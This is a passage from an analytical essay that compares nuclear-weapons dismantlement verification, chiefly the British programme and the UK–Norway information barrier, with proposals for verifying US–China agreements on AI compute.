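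Power meters alone would not reveal the hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much undeclared computing the chips' power use could conceal. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. Re-executing the declared work and applying the tightest restrictions they considered cut this to about 6%.

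None of this equipment helps with a data centre that the inspector does not know about. When a reader pointed out that the scheme would also need a way of tracking chips that both sides trusted, Cankaya agreed, but called the solutions more political than technical. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that has proposed a US–China agreement called Plan A. It estimates that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if that is right today, an agreement would give a cheat a reason to move work outside those centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats chip tracking, site inspections and export controls as ways to cover all computing above an agreed threshold, but it leaves out the legal and sovereignty disputes they would cause.

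In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling the verification in Plan A "trustless". He argues that the parties would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the bodies that settle disputes, each other's declarations of how much computing power they have, and each other not to use inspections for spying. Of these, Cankaya's scheme does most to address trust in the hardware.

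## The case that politics, not equipment, is the obstacle

Sceptics think states avoid inspection because of what they would lose under an agreement, and that better instruments would change little. Supporters of joint design and supporters of separate electronics, by contrast, both expect governments to use verification equipment if it is good enough. The sceptics' best evidence comes from Britain, which has studied how to verify cuts in nuclear weapons since 1998 but made its own cuts without outside verification.

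### The British programme

In its Strategic Defence Review of July 1998, Tony Blair's Labour government promised to keep nuclear weapons, reduce the number of warheads and develop ways to verify future reductions. It assigned the verification research to the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads. According to a supporting essay, by the time British weapons entered multilateral negotiations, the country should have "a significant national capability" to help verify the outcome.

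AWE's scientists first spent 18 months on a study, published as *Confidence, Security and Verification* (2000). They found that radiation measurements could reveal a good deal about simple plutonium warheads but became less accurate for more complex designs. Inspectors would therefore also need other evidence, such as records of a warhead's origin. The scientists considered a technical understanding of verification a "logical precursor" to a treaty among many states. But they accepted that no system could give complete confidence, and quoted the Canberra Commission, an international panel, which had said that deciding how much assurance was sufficient would take a political judgement.

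Britain was then dismantling its retired Chevaline warheads, which gave AWE a chance to measure real weapons at every stage. The United States joined the effort in 2000, but it was presented as purely British until the two governments acknowledged the American role in Barack Obama's second term. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, attributes the secrecy partly to the Bush administration's wariness of verification that relied on anything beyond a country's own capabilities. The American scientists had a good reason to take part because they could try their instruments on a warhead from outside their own arsenal.

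In 2005 Britain offered to work with any interested non-nuclear-weapon state, and a partnership with Norway followed in 2007. That partnership got most of the publicity, but Plant judges that Britain did far more work with the United States. In 2011, for example, British and American teams rehearsed a monitored dismantlement at Burghfield, where Britain assembles its warheads, using a mock-up with real fissile material and simulated explosives. AWE later worked with Sweden on detecting explosives, held an exchange with Chinese weapons scientists, and joined the Quad, a partnership of Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States.

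All this was done on a small budget. The Ministry of Defence asked members of British Pugwash, a scientists' disarmament group, to review the national programme. In *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement*, Anderson, Beach and colleagues (2012) reported that the programme had three full-time staff in 2000 and seven about a decade later. Other parts of AWE contributed roughly 12 person-years of work a year. The reviewers called the resources "seriously insufficient" and were disappointed by how little AWE had published, though they lacked the security clearance to see much of the work.

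The government spent £2.2 million on the programme in 2010–11 and £2.1 million the next year. Plant put the annual budget at £2–3 million in 2019, when the government expected to spend more than £40 billion on nuclear weapons over ten years. That puts spending on verification research at about 0.06% of spending on nuclear weapons. Plant gives less than 0.01%, apparently because he compared one year of research spending with ten years of weapons spending.

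AWE is now much busier with warheads, maintaining the current Trident warhead while designing a replacement, Astraea. AWE's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) gives its revenue for the year to March 2025 as £2.15 billion, almost all of it from running its sites and the warhead programme. Support for counter-terrorism and non-proliferation comes third among its six commitments. Verification research continues, and the UK Government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025) mentions a Quad exercise called TYPEWRITER that ended in late 2024.

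AWE also does verification work that inspectors and monitoring bodies use. It distinguishes the seismic signals of underground nuclear tests from those of earthquakes, in support of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its Aldermaston laboratory is one of two in Britain accredited to analyse samples collected by IAEA inspectors, according to UKNNL (2026), the national nuclear laboratory that runs the other. This supports the sceptics' case, because AWE's skills went into regular use in two fields where states had agreed what to monitor, while its work on verifying the dismantlement of British warheads, where they have not agreed, is still research.

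### A disarmament laboratory?

In June 2007 Britain's foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said the country should become a "disarmament laboratory". Twelve years later Plant, who had worked on arms control at AWE, asked whether it had become one or was merely a laboratory for the diplomacy of disarmament.

The timing of Beckett's speech gives some reason to be cynical. Three months earlier, more than a quarter of Labour MPs had voted against keeping Trident, and the government had won with Conservative support. Verification research gave ministers something to offer the party's nuclear sceptics without giving up the weapons. Plant thinks this was a significant part of the motive but not all of it. Blair, Beckett and the defence secretary, Des Browne, were not hardliners on deterrence. In Plant's reading, they would have liked to do more for disarmament but reluctantly decided that giving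 up the weapons was too risky.

Plant was less impressed by the programme's results than by its founders' intentions. Britain had retired its last free-fall nuclear bomb in 1998, cut the number of warheads on its submarines and announced that its stockpile would fall from 225 to 180 by the mid-2020s. These were real reductions, but other countries had to take Britain's word for them. Plant also noticed that Britain was willing to discuss dismantling warheads, which was a remote prospect, but became uncomfortable when the research began to resemble a commitment. The Quad had at first promised a model verification protocol, which could have served as a draft for real inspection rules. By 2018 it was promising only "model verification strategies", and Plant wondered whether Britain and the United States had found the original wording politically uncomfortable.

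He gave Britain a "mixed scorecard". It knew more than it had in 1998 and deserved praise for working with non-nuclear-weapon states on practical problems, but it had not become a disarmament laboratory or built the capability promised in the 1998 review.

Britain stayed out of arms control for strategic reasons, not for lack of good detectors. Its planners apparently wanted to be able to hit a target behind Moscow's missile defences, the best in the world. Britain therefore saw little room for further cuts unless Russia limited its own weapons and defences, and a perfect information barrier would not have changed that. Since Plant wrote, Britain has raised its published stockpile limit to 260 warheads, and the Federation of American Scientists reports in *Delays, Deferment, and Continuous at-Sea Deterrence* that it has drastically reduced what it tells the public about its nuclear forces.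 The government says that it cannot disarm now, partly because of threats from Russia, but that its verification work will help it to be ready when it can.

This is strong evidence that politics can stop verification before anyone needs the equipment, but weaker evidence that the equipment would have worked. Britain has never negotiated limits on its own warheads, so nobody has found out what the next obstacle would be. Plant himself regards getting equipment that both sides can trust as a fundamental problem. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors used fairly crude radiation detectors, and only to confirm that no radiation source was present. AWE had told the Pugwash reviewers that it did not yet know how to track the mass of fissile material through dismantlement.

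### Why reassurance exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2019) give a more general explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Two rivals could often save money by agreeing not to arm, and inspections could remove the fear of cheating that is usually blamed for their failure to agree. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections because an inspector who can see whether they are arming can usually see other things too, such as weaknesses to exploit in a war.

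They describe the problem with a model in which one state might arm and the other monitors it. The first state will keep its promise if it expects to lose at least as much from cheating as it gains. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance, G is the benefit of having the new weapons rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. A state that cheats loses the reward whether its attempt succeeds or is exposed, because the model assumes that everyone learns of the new weapons once they exist.

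A state has to watch its rival more closely if the rival can arm faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring has to catch at least 11% of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 30%, monitoring has to catch at least 71%.

The condition sets a minimum level of monitoring. Above some maximum level, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

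Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several failed negotiations. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, even after suspending its banned programmes, because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for broad limits on arms because they might have exposed its military weaknesses. France wouldn't accept limits without inspections because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The great powers did agree to limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

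The conflict is worst when a banned activity looks like a permitted one or takes place among other secrets. In 1967, the United States ran a trial called Field Test 34, in which inspectors watched the dismantlement of 40 real nuclear warheads and 32 fakes. Inspectors with the least access judged correctly less than half the time, while those with the most access were right about 80% of the time. AWE later set out to do better without releasing any sensitive information. When the Pugwash reviewers asked whether inspectors could at least see part of a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum, AWE's view was, "If it's useful, it's too sensitive to give away."

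Equipment still matters. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states would always reach an agreement if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, however tempting it was to cheat. Information barriers are meant to create that situation. Coe and Vaynman also attribute SALT I, the first American–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, to growing confidence that each side could monitor the other without inspections. An earlier proposal for a freeze had failed. If they are right, a device that released only the agreed answer could make some agreements possible that are impossible today.

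### Who decides how much verification is enough

Even a very good device leaves some doubt, and somebody has to decide whether that doubt is tolerable. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), Gallagher studied American debates over a nuclear test ban from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administration. She found that the assumptions about verification behind US policy shaped domestic arguments in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach. She concluded that the end of the Cold War had not settled how much verification was appropriate, or what kind, and that political coalitions would keep deciding this through compromises.

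Early in 1963, for instance, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some inspections made sense, but no scientist had calculated that either number was correct. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the episode to explain Gallagher's argument. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much risk to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

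People who oppose an agreement for other reasons can also use technical doubts against it. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, opponents stressed that a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was a real possibility, but the state would have had to find suitable rock, dig the cavity and hide other signs of the test. Supporters of the ban stressed these difficulties and the consequences of being caught.

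The same argument could easily arise over AI. If a day of Cankaya's checks found no violations, a supporter of an agreement could say that at most 0.03% of requests were violations, and an opponent could use the same calculation to reply that this still allows about five million.

Coe and Vaynman disagree with Gallagher about how much domestic politics matters. They think hawks can block agreements only because states refuse monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy them, so safer monitoring would weaken the hawks' case. Gallagher's account gives less reason for hope, because opponents who lose an argument about one kind of evasion can raise another. Each account probably fits some of the people involved. A better instrument may persuade a politician who is sincerely worried about cheating, but it won't persuade one who wants to win the race.

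### How the problems could feed each other in AI

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that these two problems would make each other worse in an AI agreement. His example is a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain size and allow it to be monitored. This would leave both free to develop AI but give each some warning of what the other was doing.

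The same computers may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of a training run could therefore learn how quickly the host country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. To prevent this, the host would restrict the data it provided. The inspector would then be less certain that the host was complying, and the inspector's domestic opponents could cite this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard would require more access, which would increase the host's fear of spying.

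Advances in AI would help inspectors find violations, but would also help them extract secrets from innocent-looking data. Even a series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs its experiments. A host would have to consider what future AI systems might infer from records the inspector had stored years before. More efficient training methods would also weaken the agreement, since a training run small enough to escape the rules might one day produce a model the rules were meant to catch.

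Daley's answer is "filterability", meaning that the host should be able to check exactly what a monitoring system collects, keeps and discloses. Cankaya's double-checked links are designed with a similar aim. Daley calls it a conjecture that anyone can achieve filterability against a determined state. His feedback loop is also a conjecture, since no one has yet negotiated an agreement of this kind. He admits that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. If a small lead in AI could become a permanent advantage, the leading country would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

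Violations may also go unpunished even when they are detected. Cankaya's case for random checks assumes that anyone caught cheating will face consequences. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) suggested that in a world without nuclear weapons, smaller countries might be afraid to impose sanctions on a great power or use force against it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process, and that hostile states will not give up capabilities they consider vital. If that is true, nobody would act on the evidence from even a perfect network tap.

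Late detection makes enforcement harder. Daley points out that if an inspector discovers a forbidden training run after someone has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. The parties would need to agree beforehand how quickly they could challenge a suspicious run and what would follow. More accurate equipment could help them act sooner, but only if they were willing to act.

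### Exchanges instead of commitments

Some advocates of US-China cooperation on AI safety conclude that the two countries should not aim for a verified agreement yet. After President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes using this dialogue for "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. They would share information about emerging threats and methods for testing models, and any binding agreement would be a bonus.

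Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, hopes that each side will learn how well the other understands the risks, though he does not expect either to trust the other's promises. If Beijing said it was testing for some danger, American officials could not simply believe it, but a detailed technical discussion would often show whether Chinese experts had thought seriously about that danger. This is useful to know, but a government can understand a risk and still take it.

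In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander similarly propose regular meetings where technical experts would share research without bargaining over it. A 2024 meeting in Geneva went badly partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander prefer the example of a statement later that year, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its policy depend on the other's, so they had to negotiate only when and how to announce their positions.

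McGuire, who wants Washington to put heavy pressure on Beijing before negotiating, has the more ambitious goal of reaching agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think this treats the talks too much like arms control. They would consider limits on AI only after the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

Neither the Carnegie plan nor the Brookings plan needs verification hardware, because neither has the countries make promises that would need checking. That makes the plans easier to start, but not obviously safer than joint work on verification. Both would have the two countries share methods for testing dangerous capabilities, and Bucknall and colleagues considered evaluations riskier to work on with a rival than verification. Sheehan recognises the danger and would share only techniques that improve safety much more than they improve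 capabilities. Parallel work also does little for a company or country that would slow down only if its rivals did, the problem raised in "Pacing the Frontier".

### The reply that early research keeps an option open

Supporters of verification research can accept most of this and still want to begin now, because political conditions can change faster than engineers can develop equipment. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that changes in domestic politics, such as a new leader or social unrest, can open the way to arms control between adversaries. States have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. Governments that wait for a political opening before starting the research may miss the opening.

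Plant argues that British officials designing the replacement warhead and its associated buildings should consider now how inspectors might one day check them. The warhead could remain in service into the last quarter of this century, and a future government might want verified reductions or want to prove that earlier ones took place. AWE's verification team contributed to the design of a new assembly and dismantlement building at Burghfield, but only to a limited extent. Companies building AI data centres face similar choices, because it is easier to leave room for splitters and seals at the start than to install them around working machines.

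Daley, too, favours testing equipment before governments commit to treaty positions. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing ideas later used to monitor the test ban, which shows that technical work can come before political agreement. AI is moving too fast for another twenty-year effort, so he proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. The tests could also let politicians argue about measured error rates instead of guesses.

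The option is worth having only if someone keeps funding it. Britain had two decades to prepare but, in Plant's judgement, still lacked a practical capability because it spent little and aimed most of the work at diplomacy. The argument also supports early research more strongly than research with a rival, since a national programme can keep the option open too. The British work that Plant considers most substantial was done with a close ally that could share nuclear secrets.

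Research can also replace the agreement it is meant to prepare for. Plant warned Norway, Sweden and Finland against providing diplomatic cover for nuclear-weapon states that did not share their aims. He suggested they judge Britain by whether it explained which future agreements its research was for, said under what political conditions it might join one, and planned its new warhead facilities with inspectors in mind. Washington and Beijing could be asked to do the same before anyone treated a joint hardware project as progress towards an agreement.

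## Did joint design produce a device both sides could trust?

The British–Norwegian information barrier is the closest thing to a test of what supporters of joint design propose. Starting in 2007, engineers from the two countries agreed on what a warhead detector should measure, designed one together and tested it on plutonium. They concluded in favour of joint design, but did not consider the detector ready for a real dismantlement.

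### Two teams and one design

The project grew out of Britain's 2005 offer to work with other countries. In late 2006, Norway's radiation protection authority, the British Ministry of Defence and VERTIC, a London nonprofit that studies verification, arranged a technical exchange. Scientists from four Norwegian laboratories met British officials and staff from AWE in early 2007, as Norway and the United Kingdom reported in 2010. One of the four was NORSAR, which monitors earthquakes and nuclear tests. VERTIC stayed on as an independent observer.

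The participants agreed to keep all the work unclassified, so they could design only for quantities that both sides could discuss. They also worked in stages. *The UK*, the UK-Norway Initiative's report on a workshop the two governments held in 2011, credits this approach with helping both sides understand the technology without breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first version of the detector recognised cobalt-60, a common radioactive material that stood in for plutonium. Cobalt-60 is easy to recognise because it emits two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies, whereas plutonium emits many weaker ones, some of which overlap.

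The two countries drew up a single design and each built a prototype from it. AWE made one in Britain, while the Institute for Energy Technology and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment made the other in Norway. Both sides therefore had engineers who had assembled the device themselves and could judge it better than if they had only read someone else's drawings. They completed the prototypes in 2009 and a second jointly agreed system in 2010, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's slides for a treaty meeting, *The United Kingdom* (2012).

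The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* stated that verification would succeed only if both parties had "full trust and confidence" in how the information barrier worked.

### What the detector measures

Reactors produce a mixture of plutonium isotopes, and the longer uranium fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 builds up alongside the plutonium-239. Weapon designers want little plutonium-240, because it emits neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. A high ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 suggests that the material was made for weapons. The final version of the detector checks whether plutonium is present and whether this ratio exceeds the agreed threshold.

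Each isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. When a gamma ray hits the detector's germanium crystal, it produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy. The electronics count the pulses at each energy, and on a graph these counts form peaks. The number of counts in a peak, C, is roughly

C = N × λ × b × ε × t

Here N is the number of atoms of the isotope, λ is the fraction of them that decay each second, and b is the average number of gamma rays of that energy per decay. The chance that such a ray escapes the object and registers in the detector is ε, and t is the measuring time. Dividing the equation for one isotope by the equation for the other gives

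N₂₃₉ / N₂₄₀ = (C₂₃₉ / C₂₄₀) × (λ₂₄₀ b₂₄₀ ε₂₄₀) / (λ₂₃₉ b₂₃₉ ε₂₃₉)

Physicists know λ and b for both isotopes. If the two gamma rays have nearly the same energy, they pass through the container about equally well, so the two values of ε almost cancel. The detector can then calculate the ratio without knowing how much plutonium is in the container or how thick the walls are. This suits a host that wants to keep the mass and shape of its plutonium secret.

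Finding the number of counts in each peak is harder. The peaks sit on a background of other radiation and may overlap, so the software has to fit curves to the data to assign counts to each isotope. A mistake at this step changes the ratio, and nobody looking at the device would know, because the data stay inside.

On the 2009 prototypes, a green light meant the declared material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. Each device then deleted all its measurements. The partners considered joint design essential because an inspector who sees only a coloured light has no data to examine and has to judge the result by what they know about the device.

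### Making the device easy to inspect

The partners used standard commercial components and kept the detector light, fairly cheap and battery-powered, so that inspectors could carry it around a site. They also divided the electronics into modules. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module with a spare, then take the original away to check it thoroughly.

Suppose the host brings ten copies of a module. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the other nine to a laboratory. If the host has tampered with one copy, there is a 90% chance that it goes to the laboratory. If the host has tampered with two or more, at least one is certain to go there. The host would escape detection only if the inspector happened to pick the sole altered copy for the measurement, or if the laboratory missed the alteration.

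The method depends on the laboratory being able to recognise an altered module, and on nobody swapping the chosen one before the measurement. After a measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data and decided between green and red, because that module had handled the host's secrets.

The data-processing module was simple by the standards of the field. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) compared the processors in eight prototype information barriers. The British–Norwegian device ran custom software on an 8-bit microcontroller, the ATmega2560, at 16 megahertz. One of the American devices collected its data on a Windows XP computer, so an inspector would have had to trust millions of lines of Microsoft's code as well as the measurement program.

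The partners wrote their own program twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code. Ada is a high-level language that people can read fairly easily, but a program called a compiler has to translate it into the binary code that the processor follows. A doctored compiler could add instructions that do not appear in the program the two sides had read and approved. In assembly code, each line corresponds closely to a single processor instruction, so the program that translates it can be much simpler than a compiler, and an engineer can compare its output with the original almost line by line. But assembly code is long and tedious to read, so an error or a trick in the program itself might escape notice.

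Both versions did the same mathematics. The partners wanted to know which would be easier to authenticate, but Norway and the United Kingdom did not say in their 2015 account of the project.

### From cobalt to plutonium

The detector had its first field test in June 2009, during a mock dismantlement in Norway. The "bomb" contained a cobalt-60 source. At several points, the hosts presented the source in a different sealed container, and an inspector watched a host take the measurement. According to NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), the inspectors used the information barrier four times and it confirmed the material each time.

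The exercise did not test whether joint design could produce a device both sides would trust. The host supplied the equipment, and everyone acted as though both sides had already authenticated and certified it. The four successes are evidence that the detector could recognise cobalt-60 through a container outside the laboratory, but not that a suspicious inspector would have believed the green light.

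A green light also did not prove that the container held a bomb, because a piece of the right material in an empty casing could have produced the same result. Specialists call this the initialisation problem: inspectors can follow an object through every stage of dismantlement and still have started with a fake. NORSAR reported that the participants thought such a detector could only ever show that an object was consistent with a nuclear weapon. They planned to add tests of the plutonium's grade and mass, which would make a fake more expensive. They added the grade test but did not mention a mass test in their 2015 description of the detector.

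In the autumn of 2012 the partners took the detector to Dounreay, a former reactor research site in the north of Scotland, and measured plutonium with Euratom inspectors present. The samples contained hundreds of grams each and varied in isotopic ratio. This was much harder than measuring cobalt-60, and afterwards the partners changed the device to make its results more accurate. In 2014 they tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised reference samples.

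The partners used these results to estimate how often the detector would wrongly pass or fail an item in a laboratory. Their 2015 working paper omits these estimates, so diplomats cannot use it to judge whether the detector was accurate enough for a treaty. None of the tests they described used a warhead. By 2015 they could say that the detector was able to confirm "in a laboratory environment" that plutonium was weapons-grade, meaning that more than a set fraction of it was plutonium-239.

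### What a threshold does to the answer

Error rates matter because a small measurement error can make a pass-or-fail device give the wrong answer when the true value is close to the limit. The following example uses invented numbers and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. This is the inverse of the partners' ratio, so an item passes if its ratio is *below* the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the measurement's random errors follow a normal bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of 0.02. If the true ratio is r, the limit is (0.10 − r)/0.02 standard deviations above it. The chance of a red light is the share of the curve above the limit.

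| True ratio | Should it pass? | Chance of a red light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | yes | 2% |
| 0.08 | yes | 16% |
| 0.09 | yes | 31% |
| 0.11 | no | 69% |
| 0.14 | no | 98% |

An honest host whose plutonium has a ratio of 0.06 will rarely get a red light on a single item. But if it presents 100 such warheads, it should expect about two red lights and has a 90% chance of at least one. If the ratio is 0.09, it should expect about 31. As with the false alarms in Cankaya's scheme, the two governments would need to agree beforehand on what happens after a red light.

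They could reduce false alarms by setting the device to pass anything that measures below 0.13. An item at 0.09 would then fail only 2% of the time, but an item at 0.11, which ought to fail, would pass 84% of the time instead of 31%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what a cheating host is likely to put in the container. Plutonium from the spent fuel of a power reactor might have a ratio of about 0.4, which would fail under either setting. Material just over the limit would often pass, but a host might have little of it or no reason to use it.

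A longer measurement would help more. If the error comes only from the randomness of radioactive decay, counting for sixteen times as long reduces it to a quarter, from 0.02 to 0.005. An item at 0.09 would then fail about 2% of the time with the limit unchanged. But longer counting does not correct a flaw in how the software fits the peaks, because it shifts every measurement in the same direction.

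Repeating a short measurement can also leak secrets. Both sides know the detector's typical error because they designed it together. An inspector who tested the same item many times and saw a red light 31% of the time could calculate that the item's ratio was about 0.09. The information barrier is supposed to hide the exact ratio. The host would therefore want a strict limit on repeat measurements, while the inspector might want another one after any surprising result.

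In the laboratory, Norway and the United Kingdom knew what was in each sample and could check whether the detector was right. At a real site, the inspecting side would not know the true ratio, and in 2015 the partners were still considering how to interpret a result in that situation.

### The partners' verdict

After eight years, the two governments believed that joint design could help treaty partners have confidence in their equipment. They recommended that the agreed specification cover the device's whole life, including the host's safety and security rules. They thought this work suited collaboration between states with and without nuclear weapons, because methods of authenticating equipment do not reveal how to build a bomb.

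They also stressed that their detector was a "research tool" for learning how to build and maintain joint confidence, and that several factors would make it challenging to use in practice. Any such equipment would face other obstacles, they wrote. Authentication is slow, some equipment might take too long to set up, and the host might not allow it in a sensitive area. Delegates at the 2011 workshop had also widely agreed that equipment both sides could trust still needed major technological development.

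Kütt and Glaser counted a device as successful only if a host would let it measure classified objects and an inspector would be highly confident in the result, which might require examining the device afterwards. They concluded in 2019 that, after about thirty years of research, no information barrier had met both conditions at once. They were proposing a rival design, so they had some reason to emphasise the failures, but their judgement fits the partners' own account, in which an inspector could not have examined the British–Norwegian data-processing module after a measurement.

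The partners never reported a full rehearsal in which AWE's specialists certified the detector for use near warheads, Norwegian specialists authenticated it, and each side tried to catch the other cheating, so this does not show that joint design failed. Joint design did settle the question the device would answer, the mathematics, the parts and the code, all of which rivals might argue about for years. Most of the remaining difficulties arise after engineers have agreed on a design, when somebody has to look after the finished device, decide whether it is still the same device, and act on its result.

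### Why the treaty and the site come first

The partners first looked for technical solutions that would work wherever a state was dismantling warheads. By 2015 they had concluded that the right solution depended heavily on the treaty and the site, because treaties have different aims and so need different evidence. Their experience with the detector suggests several more specific reasons.

An inspector can confirm only what the host has declared. NORSAR pointed out that engineers cannot add a test of mass unless the host has given some indication of it. Negotiators have to decide whether the host will do so, weighing the value of the extra evidence against the secrets it might expose. A treaty that counts warheads might need only a quick check that a container holds plutonium, whereas one that requires proof of dismantlement might need the isotopic ratio, the mass and a record of where the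 object has been.

The building and the container affect the measurement. A thick container absorbs some of the gamma rays, and plutonium stored nearby adds to the background. During the 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors considered where to use the detector, but the British hosts would not discuss how the container was made and gave little information about the building. The inspectors could not tell how well the detector would work or how the hosts might fool it, and they left without a suitable plan for inspections.

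Inspectors may also have little time. Kütt and Glaser estimate that measuring an attribute such as an isotopic ratio can take several hours. In the 2010 exercise, the hosts allowed each group of inspectors 75 minutes in the storage building, partly because of rules on explosives. An accurate detector could therefore be too slow to use on such a visit.

The ways to cheat also depend on the inspection procedure, including who keeps the detector between inspections. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that nobody can work out which risks authentication must cover without knowing that procedure. A list of security requirements written for the device alone would therefore be incomplete, even if both sides had checked the circuits carefully.

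They still saw some value in early work, because trying a general-purpose device in a particular setting is an effective way to find out what goes wrong, and they thought it might suggest remedies. They also came to see verification as a system in which several weak pieces of evidence could together be convincing. In the 2009 exercise, for example, the information barrier was needed for only one of many checks. The inspectors also used ordinary radiation monitors to check that the other containers were empty, and seals to check that nobody had opened the right one.

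This finding complicates the advice to start building AI verification hardware before there is an agreement to verify. It supports building prototypes and testing them in working data centres, where engineers can discover practical problems, but it also suggests that the prototypes may need redesigning once governments have decided what they want to know. A network tap for showing that chips are not training a model would have different requirements from one for showing which model is answering questions. Engineers could not finish either without knowing who would repair it and where it would be kept.

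### After 2015

The two governments promised detailed technical reports on the detector for later in 2015. They published the method of analysis on the project's website, where Kütt and Glaser also found the software and hardware schematics freely available. This was more open than most of the field, where designs were often proprietary, and it let other people look for mistakes.

Some of the people who found problems with the detector came from the Norwegian side. In *Investigating the method of UK*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) re-examined plutonium data collected during the detector's development. Their preliminary results included a few discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks. They also concluded that the original team had paid too little attention to background radiation, and they examined how other radioactive sources could be used to distort the result. The last two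 problems would matter a great deal at a weapons site, where other radioactive material may be nearby and the host controls the room.

In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021), Norwegian researchers tried the same method on measurements of spent reactor fuel and compared the results with PC-FRAM, an established program for working out the isotopic composition of nuclear material. Spent fuel is a demanding test because it contains many other radioactive substances. The two methods agreed well overall, but other isotopes caused some discrepancies, which the researchers considered useful for understanding how someone might fool the detector.

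These studies are encouraging about the basic measurement but less so about joint design as a way to catch errors. Two competent and friendly teams agreed on the analysis, tested it and revised it, yet later work still found weaknesses. A rival looking for a way to cheat would have had good reason to find those weaknesses first and keep them secret. Publishing the method at least gave honest researchers a chance to find them too.

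Reistad's *Disarmament Verification*, a presentation from after the main detector tests, describes the purpose of the information barrier as learning how to build joint confidence in equipment. It also says that Britain and Norway were looking into a small multilateral collaboration. The two countries later worked with Sweden and the United States in the Quad. In one Quad demonstration, at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, a partner from outside the United States supplied an American-designed device for monitoring containers. The Quad wanted to see how the plant's certification checks would affect the inspector's ability to authenticate the data. This demonstration came closer to the problem the 2009 exercise had left out, although the device did a simpler job than measuring plutonium behind an information barrier.

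Other researchers have kept trying to make the barrier easier to trust. Kütt and Glaser built one around an Apple IIe computer and its 6502 processor, a 1970s design with only about 4,200 transistors. They argued that nobody making such a chip decades ago would have planted a flaw in it to defeat a warhead inspection, because no such inspection was planned at the time. Their prototype could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes. But it compared each item with a stored measurement of a genuine one, and for a real warhead that measurement would be secret.

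*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024), from the American weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, examines supplying a device's hardware separately from its built-in software. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without a digital processor. The system passes neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within a few chosen energy ranges. A circuit made of separate analog parts does both the measurement and the analysis. Because the system does not record the full energy spectrum, it has less secret information to protect. It is still a proof of concept.

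## Is AI verification hardware simple enough for both sides to check?

The electronics that Britain and Norway found slow to authenticate were tiny compared with those in a data centre. The vintage processor in Kütt and Glaser's detector has about 4,200 transistors, while a leading AI chip has tens of billions, roughly ten million times as many. Most proposed AI verification devices fall between the two in complexity. Supporters of joint design think rivals could check enough of this equipment together, while supporters of separate electronics doubt that rivals could ever authenticate a processor that does important work.

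### From a radiation counter to an AI chip

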